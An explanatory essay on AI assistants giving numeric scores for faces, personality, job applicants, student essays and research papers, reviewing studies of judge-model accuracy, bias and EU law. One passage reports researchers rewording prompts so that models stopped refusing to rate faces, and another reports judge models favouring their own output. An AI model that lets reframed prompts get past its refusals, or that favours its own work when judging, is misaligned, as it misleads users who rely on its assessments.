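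The argument that a refusal may send users to a worse source is somewhat persuasive for faces, because cruder rating apps exist and a teenager would be better off with almost any mainstream assistant than with a bot that calls people subhuman. But it is unclear how many users go elsewhere after a refusal, and the risk that they will is a better reason to continue the conversation than to give a score. An assistant can suggest a haircut or a better-lit photo without giving a number.

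Refusing in the chat window also does little about the apps themselves, because their developers can use the same models. In pilot tests by Grandas and colleagues, some models refused to rate faces. The researchers then added two sentences of instructions that described the task as rating faces on standard psychological scales and asked for only a number. After that, the models refused 10 of 6,324 requests, and all 10 refusals came from Claude. Looksmaxxing GPT ran on ChatGPT and appeared in OpenAI's own listings, so OpenAI could have made that cruder option harder to find, regardless of how ChatGPT itself responded to selfies.

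A rough score seems acceptable for an adult who asks out of curiosity and shows no distress, as long as the assistant presents it as a guess about how strangers would rate the photo. The assistant could also offer to help choose between several photos for a dating profile. Models rank faces much better than they score them, although Grandas and colleagues tested this on photos of different people, not several photos of one person.

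### Character and intelligence from messages

The messages a user pastes in from a boyfriend are much weaker evidence than they may seem. They show how he writes to one person, usually during the weeks that prompted the request, and the user chose which ones to include. In studies of personality scoring, psychologists can check a score against questionnaires that measure the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). These studies have no such standard test for selfishness, though low agreeableness comes fairly close.

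For *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) collected interviews with 555 American adults about recent emotional and social experiences. The participants also took a ten-question personality test in the same session. Three models read the transcripts and estimated the participants' answers and trait scores. The highest correlation for any single question was .27, for "tends to be lazy", and the highest for any trait was .25, for conscientiousness. Some correlations were negative.

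The scores were nevertheless very repeatable. When GPT-4o mini scored the traits three times, the ICCs ranged from .81 to 1.00. A user who asked again to check the answer would get much the same number and might well trust it more, without good reason. Most estimates also fell within one point of the person's own answer on the five-point scale, but a model that gave everybody a 3 would be within one point of everyone who scored 2, 3 or 4.

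The models did worse on short texts. With only the first 100 tokens or so of a transcript, most correlations fell below .06, while with about 1,000 tokens the best ones reached around .22. A handful of text messages is closer in length to the 100-token excerpts. The models were small or are now old, and a questionnaire with two questions per trait measures each trait imprecisely, so better models and longer questionnaires would probably raise the correlations somewhat.

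Other studies report higher correlations. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) reviews earlier work and finds many correlations between .3 and .5, along with some near zero or negative. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), the model held a guided conversation with each participant and could follow up on vague answers. Its scores correlated with those from a 50-question test at .38 to .58. Participants rated both sets of results about 4 out of 5 for accuracy, even though the two often disagreed, so people's feeling that a personality profile fits them is apparently not a sensitive check of its accuracy.

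A correlation describes a group, so applying it to one person takes some arithmetic. Suppose a model places someone at the 84th percentile for conscientiousness, one standard deviation above average. The table shows where the questionnaire would probably place the same person if both sets of scores follow bell curves.

| Correlation | Source | Best guess for the questionnaire | 95% range | Same half of the population |
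|---|---|---|---|---|
| .27 | Zhu and colleagues, best single question | 61st percentile | 5th to 98th | 59% |
| .38 | *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, lowest trait | 65th percentile | 8th to 99th | 62% |
| .58 | *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, highest trait | 72nd percentile | 15th to 99th | 70% |

The last column uses the same formula as the foundation's two readers. Even at a correlation of .58, a person the model rates "very conscientious" could easily be less conscientious than average. These correlations are high enough for a researcher comparing thousands of people, but a score out of ten for one boyfriend is mostly noise.

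None of these studies measured intelligence, so their correlations don't apply to it. Intelligence tests do provide scores to check an estimate against, but text messages mainly show vocabulary, spelling and how much trouble the writer took. Someone typing on a bus in a second language could look much less able than they are.

Adding a photograph may make matters worse. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* found that when GPT-4o judged character from pairs of faces, it chose the face that human stereotypes would predict about 81% of the time for positive traits and 72% for negative ones. A score for looks can mean little more than agreement with a panel of people, but a whole panel can be wrong about someone's competence or honesty, and a model that agrees with it will be wrong too.

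The assistant can still help the person who pasted in the messages by pointing out, for example, that he changed the subject each time she asked about money, or that he apologised twice and she didn't reply. She can check these observations against the messages, and she knows things about the relationship that the assistant doesn't.

### Scoring job applicants

An employer usually gives the model a résumé and a job description. Ideally, the score would predict how well each candidate would do the job, but employers never learn this about the people they reject. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, describe a related problem for outside auditors, who rarely have a large collection of résumés with a known correct ranking. A mistake mostly harms the candidate, who may never hear that there was a score.

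Researchers can get around the missing target by writing résumés whose order is known in advance. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) started with one résumé for each of 14 jobs in India and made versions that lacked up to three required qualifications or had up to three extra ones, for a total of 210 résumés. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download, then judged each résumé 20 times. This test is easier than real screening because the résumés differed only in those qualifications, so a model that fails it probably shouldn't be used to screen applicants.

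Scores from 0 to 100 reflected changes in a résumé's qualifications better than a five-point scale or a yes-or-no decision did. For a software job, MiniMax-M3 gave the original résumé an average score of 72.0, the version without three required qualifications 59.5, and the version with three extra qualifications 81.2. When Roy and colleagues asked it only for a yes-or-no decision, it shortlisted all three versions every time. The finer scale carried useful information here, so fine-grained scores are not always falsely precise.

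The same score can mean different things from different models. Roy and colleagues found the cut-off that best matched each model's own yes-or-no decisions, which was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. A candidate who scored 65 would be a likely yes from the first two models and a likely no from the others. An employer who switches models but keeps the old cut-off could change who gets an interview without noticing.

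Comparing candidates directly avoids cut-offs, but the order of the résumés affects the choice. All four models chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. When it came first, Nemotron and DeepSeek chose it less than half the time. Checklists also gave uneven results. When asked whether each qualification was present, the models identified between 26% and 87% of the missing required ones.

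Roy and colleagues found that surnames linked to caste had no overall effect on scores, although some individual scores changed a great deal with the name. Removing names doesn't remove every clue to a person's background. In *Invisible Filters* (2025), GPT-4o scored anonymised interview transcripts from India below those from the UK on all four job-related measures. The transcripts came from different people, so some of the gap could reflect what they said rather than how they said it. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping the job-related content the same across 41 versions of a résumé, 40 of which contain different social or cultural markers. All 41 should therefore get the same score. Only the top scorers make its simulated shortlist, so losing a single point out of 100 can keep someone from getting an interview.

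A sensible employer would test the model on its own vacancies before using any cut-off score, and have a person read the applications that score near the cut-off. If an employer pastes one résumé into a chat window, the assistant can list each job requirement, quote the line of the résumé that meets it, and flag any requirements it couldn't find. A recruiter can check that list in a couple of minutes, but can't check a bare score such as 65.

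### European law on scoring people

The EU already restricts some scoring of people. The main precedent is the EU Court of Justice's 2023 judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

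The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the person could be left without an explanation, because the agency would not owe one and the bank would not have one to give.

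Such scoring is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if national or EU law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. The judgment was about credit, but the GDPR's preamble also mentions online recruitment without human intervention. A firm that sells candidate scores to employers who nearly always follow them seems to be in much the same position as SCHUFA.

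The EU AI Act bans some scoring outright. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that evaluate people over a period of time from their social behaviour or personality, where the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to bad treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a one-time rating based on data from a single context is not prohibited scoring under the European Commission's guidelines. The ban is therefore very unlikely to cover a score for a selfie. A landlord who turned away tenants because of a personality score built from years of their social media posts would be much more likely to violate it.

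Hiring falls under a different part of the EU AI Act, *Annex III*, which classes systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk. This brings duties such as risk management and human oversight, which the European Union has postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, employers have to comply with the GDPR but not with the high-risk rules. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* reports that, under the draft, a tool can still be high-risk if its output heavily influences which candidates advance, even if a person signs off the decision.

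The foundation with 200 scholarship essays is harder to classify. Annex III also covers systems that determine admission to educational institutions, but a private scholarship only pays for a student's place. If the foundation operates in the EU and rejects everyone below a certain score without reading their essays, Article 22 of the GDPR looks like the more immediate problem.

### Asking about yourself and asking about someone else

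Someone who asks for a rating of their own face has agreed to it, knows whether the photo is a bad one, and can ignore the answer, but none of this is true of a person rated in their absence. A boyfriend rated on his messages, for example, can't explain one that reads badly out of context, and he may never find out that a 3 out of 10 for kindness contributed to the breakup. The GDPR's consent exception also requires consent from the person the decision affects, and the user can't give it for them.

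Assistants should be willing to discuss people who aren't there, as friends often do with each other. Otherwise nobody could get advice about a difficult boss or a frightening partner. A woman who asks whether her partner's messages are controlling may be in danger, and an assistant that answered with a remark about his privacy would be neglecting her safety. The assistant should say which messages are worrying and why, and tell her where she can get help. A score adds almost nothing to that, and a low one for "controlling" could falsely reassure her.

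By submitting a résumé, job applicants accept being judged, but only for the job. An assistant can therefore compare the résumé with the listed requirements. It should not guess at the candidate's intelligence or personality, even if the employer asks, because the evidence for such guesses is weak and the candidate has no chance to respond to them.

The clearest case for declining is when a user uploads photographs of classmates and asks the assistant to rank them by looks. The assistant could probably produce a ranking that many strangers would agree with, which would make it more hurtful if it got around the school. All the harm would fall on the classmates, and the user would lose very little if the assistant declined.

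## When the request is to score an essay or an idea

A score for an essay has a clearer target than a score for someone's kindness, because schools and universities already pay people to mark essays. If a model's marks usually match those of trained markers, its 7 is a reasonable forecast of the mark they would give. A score for an idea has at least two possible targets. A founder who asks for a rating of a business plan may want to know what investors will think of it next month, or whether the business will still exist in five years. A model could be good at predicting investors' reactions but useless at predicting whether the business will survive.

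### Measuring agreement with markers

Studies of essay scoring most often report agreement as quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK, according to *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a synthesis of this research. QWK compares how far apart two sets of scores are with how far apart they would be if someone shuffled them:

QWK = 1 − (average squared difference on the same essay) ÷ (average squared difference when scores are paired at random)

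A QWK of 1 means the scores are identical, 0 means they agree no better than randomly paired scores would, and a negative value means they agree less than that. The table shows an invented example with four essays.

| Essay | Markers | Model misses two essays by 1 | Model misses one essay by 2 | Model gives every essay a 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
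| D | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| QWK | | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

In the first version, the squared differences are 1, 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.5. Pairing each of the markers' four scores with each of the model's four gives 16 pairs, with an average squared difference of 1.5, so QWK is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67. The second version also has two points of error in total, but both are on one essay, and squaring makes one two-point error count for more than two one-point errors. The third model comes within a point of the markers on three of the four essays but still has a QWK of zero, because its scores don't distinguish between the essays.

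*Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (2025) gives the usual labels for QWK values, with 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial". These are only rough guides. Like the ICC, QWK drops when the essays are all about equally good. It also squares the differences between scores, which treats the step from 5 to 6 as equal to the step from 7 to 8, and nobody has shown that these steps are equal for essay marks.

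### How well models mark university work

Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The assignments were coursework and exam answers that staff had already marked out of 100 in the ordinary way. The researchers used a fifth of them to pick the best of 27 prompts for each model, then tested the models on the other 608.

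The table gives each model's typical error in marks (the root mean square, which counts large errors more heavily). The second column shows the error from giving every assignment the university's average mark, which equals the standard deviation of the human marks. The last column shows the best QWK that any model or combination of models achieved.

| University | Average mark for everyone | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 | Best QWK |
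|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 9.0 | 8.2 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 0.62 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 11.2 | 10.6 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 0.35 |
| Nottingham | 7.0 | 7.6 | 6.7 | 7.6 | 0.42 |

At Nottingham, giving every essay the average mark is more accurate than using either Claude or GPT. Claude's main problem there was that it marked 3.7 points too low on average. Without that offset, its typical error would fall to about 6.6. Removing GPT's offset would reduce its typical error only to about 7.0, which is no better than giving every essay the average mark. The prompts chosen for all three models included the usual distribution of grades, so the models had information about the average.

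The models ranked the assignments somewhat as the staff did. GPT's marks at Cambridge had a rank correlation of .67 with the staff's. Corsi and colleagues cite older research in which correlations between pairs of human markers on compulsory courses in British psychology degrees ranged from .47 to .93, so the Cambridge result is within the human range. At the other two universities, no single model had a correlation above .46.

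The models' average error was much lower at Cambridge than at Manchester Metropolitan, even though the models and prompts were the same. Corsi and colleagues worked out that the mix of grades explained only about an eighth of this gap. More than half of Cambridge's marks fell in the 60s, where the models did best, but even among assignments with marks in that range, the combined models' average error was 5.4 points at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge. The rest of the gap could come from the assignments, the students' writing or the way staff mark, and the study can't separate these.

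Another university test went much worse. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) compared several models with human raters on student essays and found QWK values between −0.04 and 0.02, which is what random pairing would give. The criteria included originality and feasibility, which people also want assessed in an idea. The models agreed with each other somewhat on originality and hardly at all on feasibility.

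### Bunching, harshness and second-language writers

All three models in the British study bunched their marks around 60. They marked about 12 points higher than staff on assignments that staff had given less than 50, and about 12 points lower on those that staff had placed in the top class (70 and above). When staff marked two assignments ten points apart, the models marked them only about three points apart on average.

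Some of this would happen with any imperfect marker. The assignments with the highest marks include a few that had a generous human marker, so a second marker would tend to score the group lower. A marker who is unsure also avoids large errors by staying near the average. But scores that stay near the average can badly mislead a student who uses them to track progress. If revisions follow the same pattern, a student who improves an essay from a 50 to a 70 would see the model's mark rise by only five or six points, and might conclude that the revision had barely helped.

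Corsi and colleagues explicitly told the models not to squeeze marks into the middle, but this improved none of them and made Claude slightly worse. Stretching the marks afterwards restored their spread but also stretched every individual error. After a correction for harshness, stretching Claude's marks raised its QWK from 0.46 to 0.49 and its average error from 6.7 to 7.6 points. A university choosing a system by QWK alone would pick the stretched version, even though it gives the typical student a less accurate mark.

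On average the models were a little harsh, by 0.8 to 4.2 points depending on the model and university, whereas they were far too generous when rating faces. But the essay prompts were written from the marker's point of view, and a student who says "this is my essay" may get a kinder answer.

Asking several assistants is less of a check than it seems. The three models erred in the same direction on 63% of the assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Agreement among the models was highest at Manchester Metropolitan, where their agreement with the staff was lowest. So an applicant who gets a 7 from three assistants has weaker evidence than three independent scores would provide.

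There is less evidence on second-language writers. Corsi and colleagues did not compare students by first language, but they cite earlier studies in which machine scores varied with the writer's first language. The bias was strongest when the model had correctly inferred that language from the text. Corsi and colleagues' own results suggest how this could happen. The models' combined marks correlated reliably with 20 of the 33 surface features measured, such as vocabulary, sentence complexity and writing errors, while staff marks correlated reliably with five. A student with good ideas in plain or slightly awkward English might therefore lose more marks with a model than with a lecturer, although the study doesn't show that this happened.

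### Scoring research papers

The information scientist Thelwall, with various co-authors, has spent several years testing whether models can judge the quality of research. These tests usually use the Research Excellence Framework (REF), a national assessment in which panels of senior researchers score British universities' work from one to four stars. The panels' scores for individual articles are unknown, so *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) uses the submitting department's average score instead.

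By that standard, the models' scores are somewhat informative. *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?* (2024) found positive correlations across the arts and humanities, although these were the weakest of any broad area. In *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025), ChatGPT's average scores for departments' research environments typically correlated with the panels' at .65 to .80, but there was no significant relationship in classics.

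Scores for single articles are much weaker. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) reports tests on 2,780 articles in health and life sciences, with one researcher's scores as the target. Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, read only the title and abstract. Across one group of prompts that meant the same thing, the correlation between its average scores and the researcher's ranged from .18 to .28. In one run it gave three stars to 2,643 of the articles, or 95%. In more than 1.6 million requests it never gave an article one star.

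Even when a model gives nearly everything the same score, repeating the request recovers some information. In an invented example of this from the same paper, a person has scored four articles, and a model has scored each of them five times.

| Article | Person's score | Model's five scores | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3.2 |
| B | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 |
| C | 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 | 2.8 |
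| D | 1 | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.6 |

The averages put the articles in the right order. But with only one score for each article, drawn at random from its five, the best and worst articles would tie 48% of the time (0.8 × 0.6).

Yet averaging doesn't make the scores any more accurate. A single random draw would match the person's score 35% of the time across the four articles. The rounded averages are all 3, so they match for one article in four. Averaging removes only the random variation in the model's answers. For article D, more repetitions bring the average closer to the model's typical answer of about 2.6, even though the person gave it a 1. The order improves because an occasional 4 or 2 moves the average up or down, which is enough to sort the articles even when the model's most common score is wrong.

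In this example the averages happen to follow a straight line:

model's average = 2.4 + 0.2 × person's score

Anyone who knew that formula could work backwards from 2.6 to the correct score of 1. But finding the formula requires articles that people have already scored, and working backwards multiplies every error by five. If just one of B's five scores had been a 2, its average would have been 2.8, and the formula would have lowered B from three stars to two. Stretching the psychology students' marks failed for the same reason.

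A foundation with 200 essays can therefore use average scores to sort them, which doesn't help an applicant who has only one. Its staff could send the lowest-scoring tenth to a human reader for a quick check, and it wouldn't matter to them whether 2.6 was the "right" score for an essay. But averaging helps little when the scores hardly vary. The models that marked the psychology assignments gave nearly identical marks each time, so repetition would have added almost nothing.

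It also matters why the scores correlate with experts' opinions. *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT* (2025) reports that ChatGPT scores articles best from the title and abstract and worse from the full text, whereas a careful reviewer would surely do better with the full text. The paper concludes that ChatGPT is guessing at a suitable score and not really evaluating the research, but that its guesses can still be useful, much as citation counts are.

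That seems right for articles whose authors didn't know a model would read them. Once authors know, they can write abstracts that sound rigorous and important, and the correlation may disappear. College applicants who revise an essay until an assistant rates it highly are already doing this.

### Expert opinion and later success

When scoring an idea, an assistant can try to predict an expert panel's opinion. A single expert's opinion is not a very good target, because agreement between journal reviewers is only about .34. Later success is harder to predict and may have little to do with what experts think now, just as the Dutch readers' scores barely predicted first-year grades.

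An idea can also seem better in a proposal than it proves in practice, so a judge that reads only the proposal may overrate it. The research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own staff's work, including planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the models could produce promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out.

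A business plan has the further problem that most new ventures don't meet their founders' hopes. Suppose that 5% of plans succeed, and that a model gives 8 or more to 60% of the plans that will succeed and 30% of those that won't. The model has real skill, since it is twice as likely to praise a future success. But the chance that a plan with an 8 succeeds is

0.05 × 0.6 ÷ (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 0.095

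or a little under 10%. These figures are invented, but the same thing happens whenever success is rare and the judge is only fairly good. A founder who reads 8 out of 10 as "this will probably work" has misunderstood the score badly, and the assistant's reply should not encourage that reading.

The assistant would help more by breaking the idea into claims the founder can check. It might say that the plan assumes restaurants will pay £200 a month, that nothing in the plan supports this figure, and that asking ten restaurant owners would take an afternoon. If the founder wants a prediction about investors, the assistant can give that too, as long as it says whose opinion it is predicting.

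### When the model wrote the work

Many people ask an assistant to improve an essay and then score the result, which means it is judging its own writing. If it favours that writing, it might tell an applicant to send its version even when the applicant's own draft was better. A person's work can still be better than a leading model's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's real work tasks, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

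Models tend to favour their own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) covers a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability did not reduce this preference and could make it stronger.

The preference varies in strength. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that judge models favoured stories from their own model family only slightly. But the judges read stories written by models, so the experiment doesn't show how they would choose between a model's essay and a person's. An applicant who has both their own version and a model's would do better to show them to a person.

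### Comparing two drafts instead of scoring them

An applicant with two drafts could ask which is better instead of asking for scores. The applicant then doesn't have to work out what a 7 means, and the model's answer is often more informative. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a GPT-5 judge could score machine-written responses anywhere from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. As a result, 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt got identical scores. When the researchers showed the judge 7,000 pairs side by side, it seldom called a tie and was more reliable than the separate scores at identifying the better response. Its accuracy rose from 66% when the two responses were close in quality to 94% when they were far apart.

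A comparison can also produce a winner when there is hardly any difference between the answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of machine-written answers. Each model compared every pair 50 times and scored each answer separately 50 times. On a ten-point scale, the average gap between the two answers' scores was only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other, but the models still usually picked a winner. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority for that pair, and for about a quarter of the pairs the share was more than 20%. One of the models also tended to favour the answer in first position.

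Yagubyan concludes that forcing a choice can exaggerate weak or nonexistent differences. Another possible explanation is that the judge had real preferences in some pairs that the scores couldn't show. The answers were deliberately well matched and averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, which left little room for a better answer to score higher. About a third of the pairs got the same verdict all 50 times, which is hard to explain as random choice, though the repeated verdict could still be wrong.

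Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, defend comparisons from a different direction. They use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into a ranking, which gives each text a strength and predicts that text A beats text B with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B))

If two texts differ in strength by 3, the stronger text wins about 95% of the time, but if they differ by 0.1, it wins only about 52% of the time, so even a good judge should look inconsistent on close pairs. Most of the inconsistency researchers complain about comes from these pairs, and mixing up two nearly equal texts does little harm to a long ranking. Brocai and Becker found, in a simulation and on two collections of texts that people had rated, that the usual consistency checks were only weakly related to how well a judge ranked the texts.

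This is reassuring for the foundation, at least for scores that aren't near its cut-off. It helps the applicant much less, because judges are unreliable on pairs as close as an essay and a light revision of it. The assistant should compare the drafts in both orders and, if the winner changes, say that it can't tell which is better. It can still point out that the second draft has a better opening and the first a clearer ending, so that the applicant can combine them.

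Comparing two drafts also doesn't show the applicant whether either is good. If there are sample essays with known marks, the assistant can compare the applicant's draft with those. "Better than the sample that got a 5, but worse than the one that got an 8" gives the applicant an idea of the draft's level, and anyone can read the samples and disagree.

### What would justify a number

Suppose a Nottingham student asks an assistant what mark an essay will get. To answer "64" as a forecast, the assistant needs to know what the mark is for, whose marks it is predicting, and how close its predictions usually are to the actual marks.

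The university's mark scheme answers the first question and gives the student something to check the 64 against. It probably won't make the model more accurate, since the full mark scheme improved none of the three models in the British study and made Gemini clearly worse.

"Human markers" is too vague an answer to the second question. The same model with the same prompt did well at Cambridge and poorly at Manchester Metropolitan, so evidence from one group of markers doesn't carry over to another. The assistant should name the specific group, such as second-year psychology markers at Nottingham.

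Answering the third question requires a test with the same model, the same prompt and similar essays. A department could run one on about 150 old essays it has already marked. It should look at the average error as well as QWK, check whether the model is more accurate than giving every essay the average mark, and examine the results for second-language writers separately. If the average error is six marks, the student should hear that along with the score of 64.

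Very few people who use a chat assistant have any of this. The applicant hasn't named a college, and no one has compared the assistant's scores with those of that college's readers. Its 7 is therefore only an impression. The assistant may still give that score if asked, but it shouldn't say or imply that an admissions officer would give the same one.

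## Choosing the scale and defining its points

An applicant who asks for a score out of ten has already chosen the scale. The foundation with 200 essays and a developer building a grading program can choose their own, so they have to decide which numbers to offer and how to describe what each one means. Most research on judge models is about which numbers to offer, but the descriptions seem to matter more.

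### Zero to five, ten or a hundred

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* compared scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students scored the same 150 items on each scale, with about a week or more between scales so that they would not remember their earlier scores. Six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also scored these items. Each of six tasks had 25 items: judging how similar two sentences are, how toxic a text is, how sound a moral decision is, how truthful an answer is, how good an open-ended answer is, and how good a news summary is.

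The researchers averaged the people's scores and the models' scores for each item, then computed the intraclass correlation (ICC) between the two averages. It was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. They therefore recommend 0–5, but note that the best scale can depend on the task.

This is thin evidence against scoring out of ten. With 150 items, each ICC has a margin of error of roughly 0.05. Using the same items on every scale makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the gap between 0.853 and 0.840 could still easily be chance. The dip at 0–10 also depends on who did the rating. Agreement between the models and the six women fell only from 0.831 on 0–5 to 0.805 on 0–10, while agreement with the six men fell from 0.839 to 0.751. In a group of six, one or two people who used the 0–10 scale unusually could cause such a drop. For open-ended answers, 0–10 gave the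 best agreement of the three scales.

The results don't show that coarse scales are better either. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so giving 3.7 out of 5 was as easy as giving 74 out of 100. The experiment tested the range of the numbers, not how many distinctions a rater could make. If fewer points were an advantage, 0–100 should have done worst, but it beat 0–10.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found a small advantage for finer scales. Ten recent models rated the sentiment and toxicity of machine-written sentences that 10 or 15 people had each rated from 1 to 7. After conversion to the seven-point scale, the average error was 0.44 points when the models used 0–100 or decimals from 0 to 1, and 0.55 when they used whole numbers from 1 to 7 or from −3 to 3. Some of this gap arises because the average of 15 people's ratings is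 rarely a whole number, so a judge restricted to whole numbers will miss it slightly even if its judgement is perfect. A fine scale therefore suits a judge meant to predict a group's average, but the result doesn't show that the judge can tell a 73 from a 74.

Models using the −3 to 3 scale rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, probably because 0 looks like "neutral", but on this scale it means halfway to the most toxic text possible.

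*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* shows that a model's scores on different scales agree more closely for some tasks than for others. When a model scored the same items from 0 to 5 and again from 0 to 10, the average intraclass correlation (ICC) between the two sets of scores was .95 for toxicity and .94 for sentence similarity, but only .79 for summaries and .73 for open-ended answers. Run-to-run variation probably accounts for some of the disagreement. Still, an application essay is more like an open-ended answer than a pair of sentences, so a model that gives an essay 4 out of 5 may not give it 8 out of 10.

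### What a panel's agreement hides

For summaries on the 0–5 scale, the reliability was 0.930 for the twelve people and 0.573 for the six models. Both figures describe the average score of a whole panel, which is more reliable than any one member's score because individual differences partly cancel out. Suppose that real differences between summaries contribute a variance of v to one rater's scores, and that the rater's own quirks and errors contribute e. Averaging k raters keeps all of v but only e ÷ k:

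reliability of one rater = v ÷ (v + e)

reliability of the panel, R = v ÷ (v + e ÷ k)

Combining the two gives the reliability of one rater from the panel's figure:

single-rater ICC = R ÷ (k − (k − 1)R)

For the people, this is 0.930 ÷ (12 − 11 × 0.930), or about 0.53. For the models, it is 0.573 ÷ (6 − 5 × 0.573), or about 0.18. The table applies the same conversion to other tasks.

| Task (0–5 scale) | Twelve people | One person | Six models | One model |
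|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 0.978 | 0.79 | 0.969 | 0.84 |
| Toxicity | 0.953 | 0.63 | 0.963 | 0.81 |
| Open-ended answers | 0.899 | 0.43 | 0.632 | 0.22 |
| Summaries | 0.930 | 0.53 | 0.573 | 0.18 |

The comparison of panels on summaries also gives the people a slight advantage, because there were twice as many of them. But six people would still have reached about 0.87.

An applicant normally gets one score from one model, so the last column is the relevant one. Single models agreed with each other much less than single people did on summaries and open-ended answers, but more on toxicity and sentence similarity. Each row is based on only 25 items. The six models are also old, and one of them, Mistral 7B, is small, so newer models may well agree better on summaries. Averaging would also hide any weak agreement among newer models, so anyone who sees a reliability of 0.9 reported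 for a panel of judge models should check how many judges were on it.

### How many points models use

A judge with more points available won't necessarily use them. In an older test by Jolley and a co-author, GPT-4 scored texts from 0 to 10 by the share of words misspelt, so that 3 meant 30%. It typically gave a 10 to any text with at least 10% misspelt. Anyone could check these scores by counting, unlike scores for the quality of an essay.

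Models have improved a great deal since then but still give some scores far more often than others. For *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three recent models score 15,406 machine-written responses from 0 to 100. The models used only 33 to 37 of the 101 available values, and between 75% and 99.6% of their scores were multiples of five. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 70% of the scores were 45, 65, 75 or 85.

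Even 33 is a generous count, because it treats a score that a model used twice the same as one it used thousands of times. Gondara and colleagues therefore also look at how often two randomly chosen responses get the same score:

effective number of levels = 1 ÷ chance of a tie

We can estimate how many levels a judge effectively uses from how often it gives two essays the same score. A judge that used ten scores equally often would tie one time in ten, which gives ten levels. One that gave half the essays an 80 and the other half an 85 would have two levels, whatever its scale. On the 0–100 scale, the three models tied between 10% and 14% of the time, which is equivalent to between 7 and 10 levels. The 1–5 scale was equivalent to between 3 and 4 levels, so about twenty times as many points gave only about two to three times the resolution.

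The extra levels did carry some information. DeepSeek's top-scored response was also GPT-4's top choice 61% of the time on the 0–100 scale, 58% on the 1–5 scale and 51% when DeepSeek could only accept or reject. Agreement with GPT-4 is not the same as agreement with people, but a 0–100 scale also did best in the résumé tests.

A model's tendency to pick certain numbers can also distort its scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 mini to score answers on deliberately awkward ranges. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, which it gave 58.5% of the time. A 7.0 converts to only 80 out of 100, yet the model had given the same answers full marks 79% of the time on a 0–5 scale. The distortion shrank when the researchers told the model that a fully correct or excellent answer earns the maximum. For maths problems, the share of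 scores that differed by more than 10 points from their 0–5 equivalents fell from 65% to 3%. For open-ended answers, it fell only from 97% to 72%, perhaps because "excellent" is much harder to recognise than "correct".

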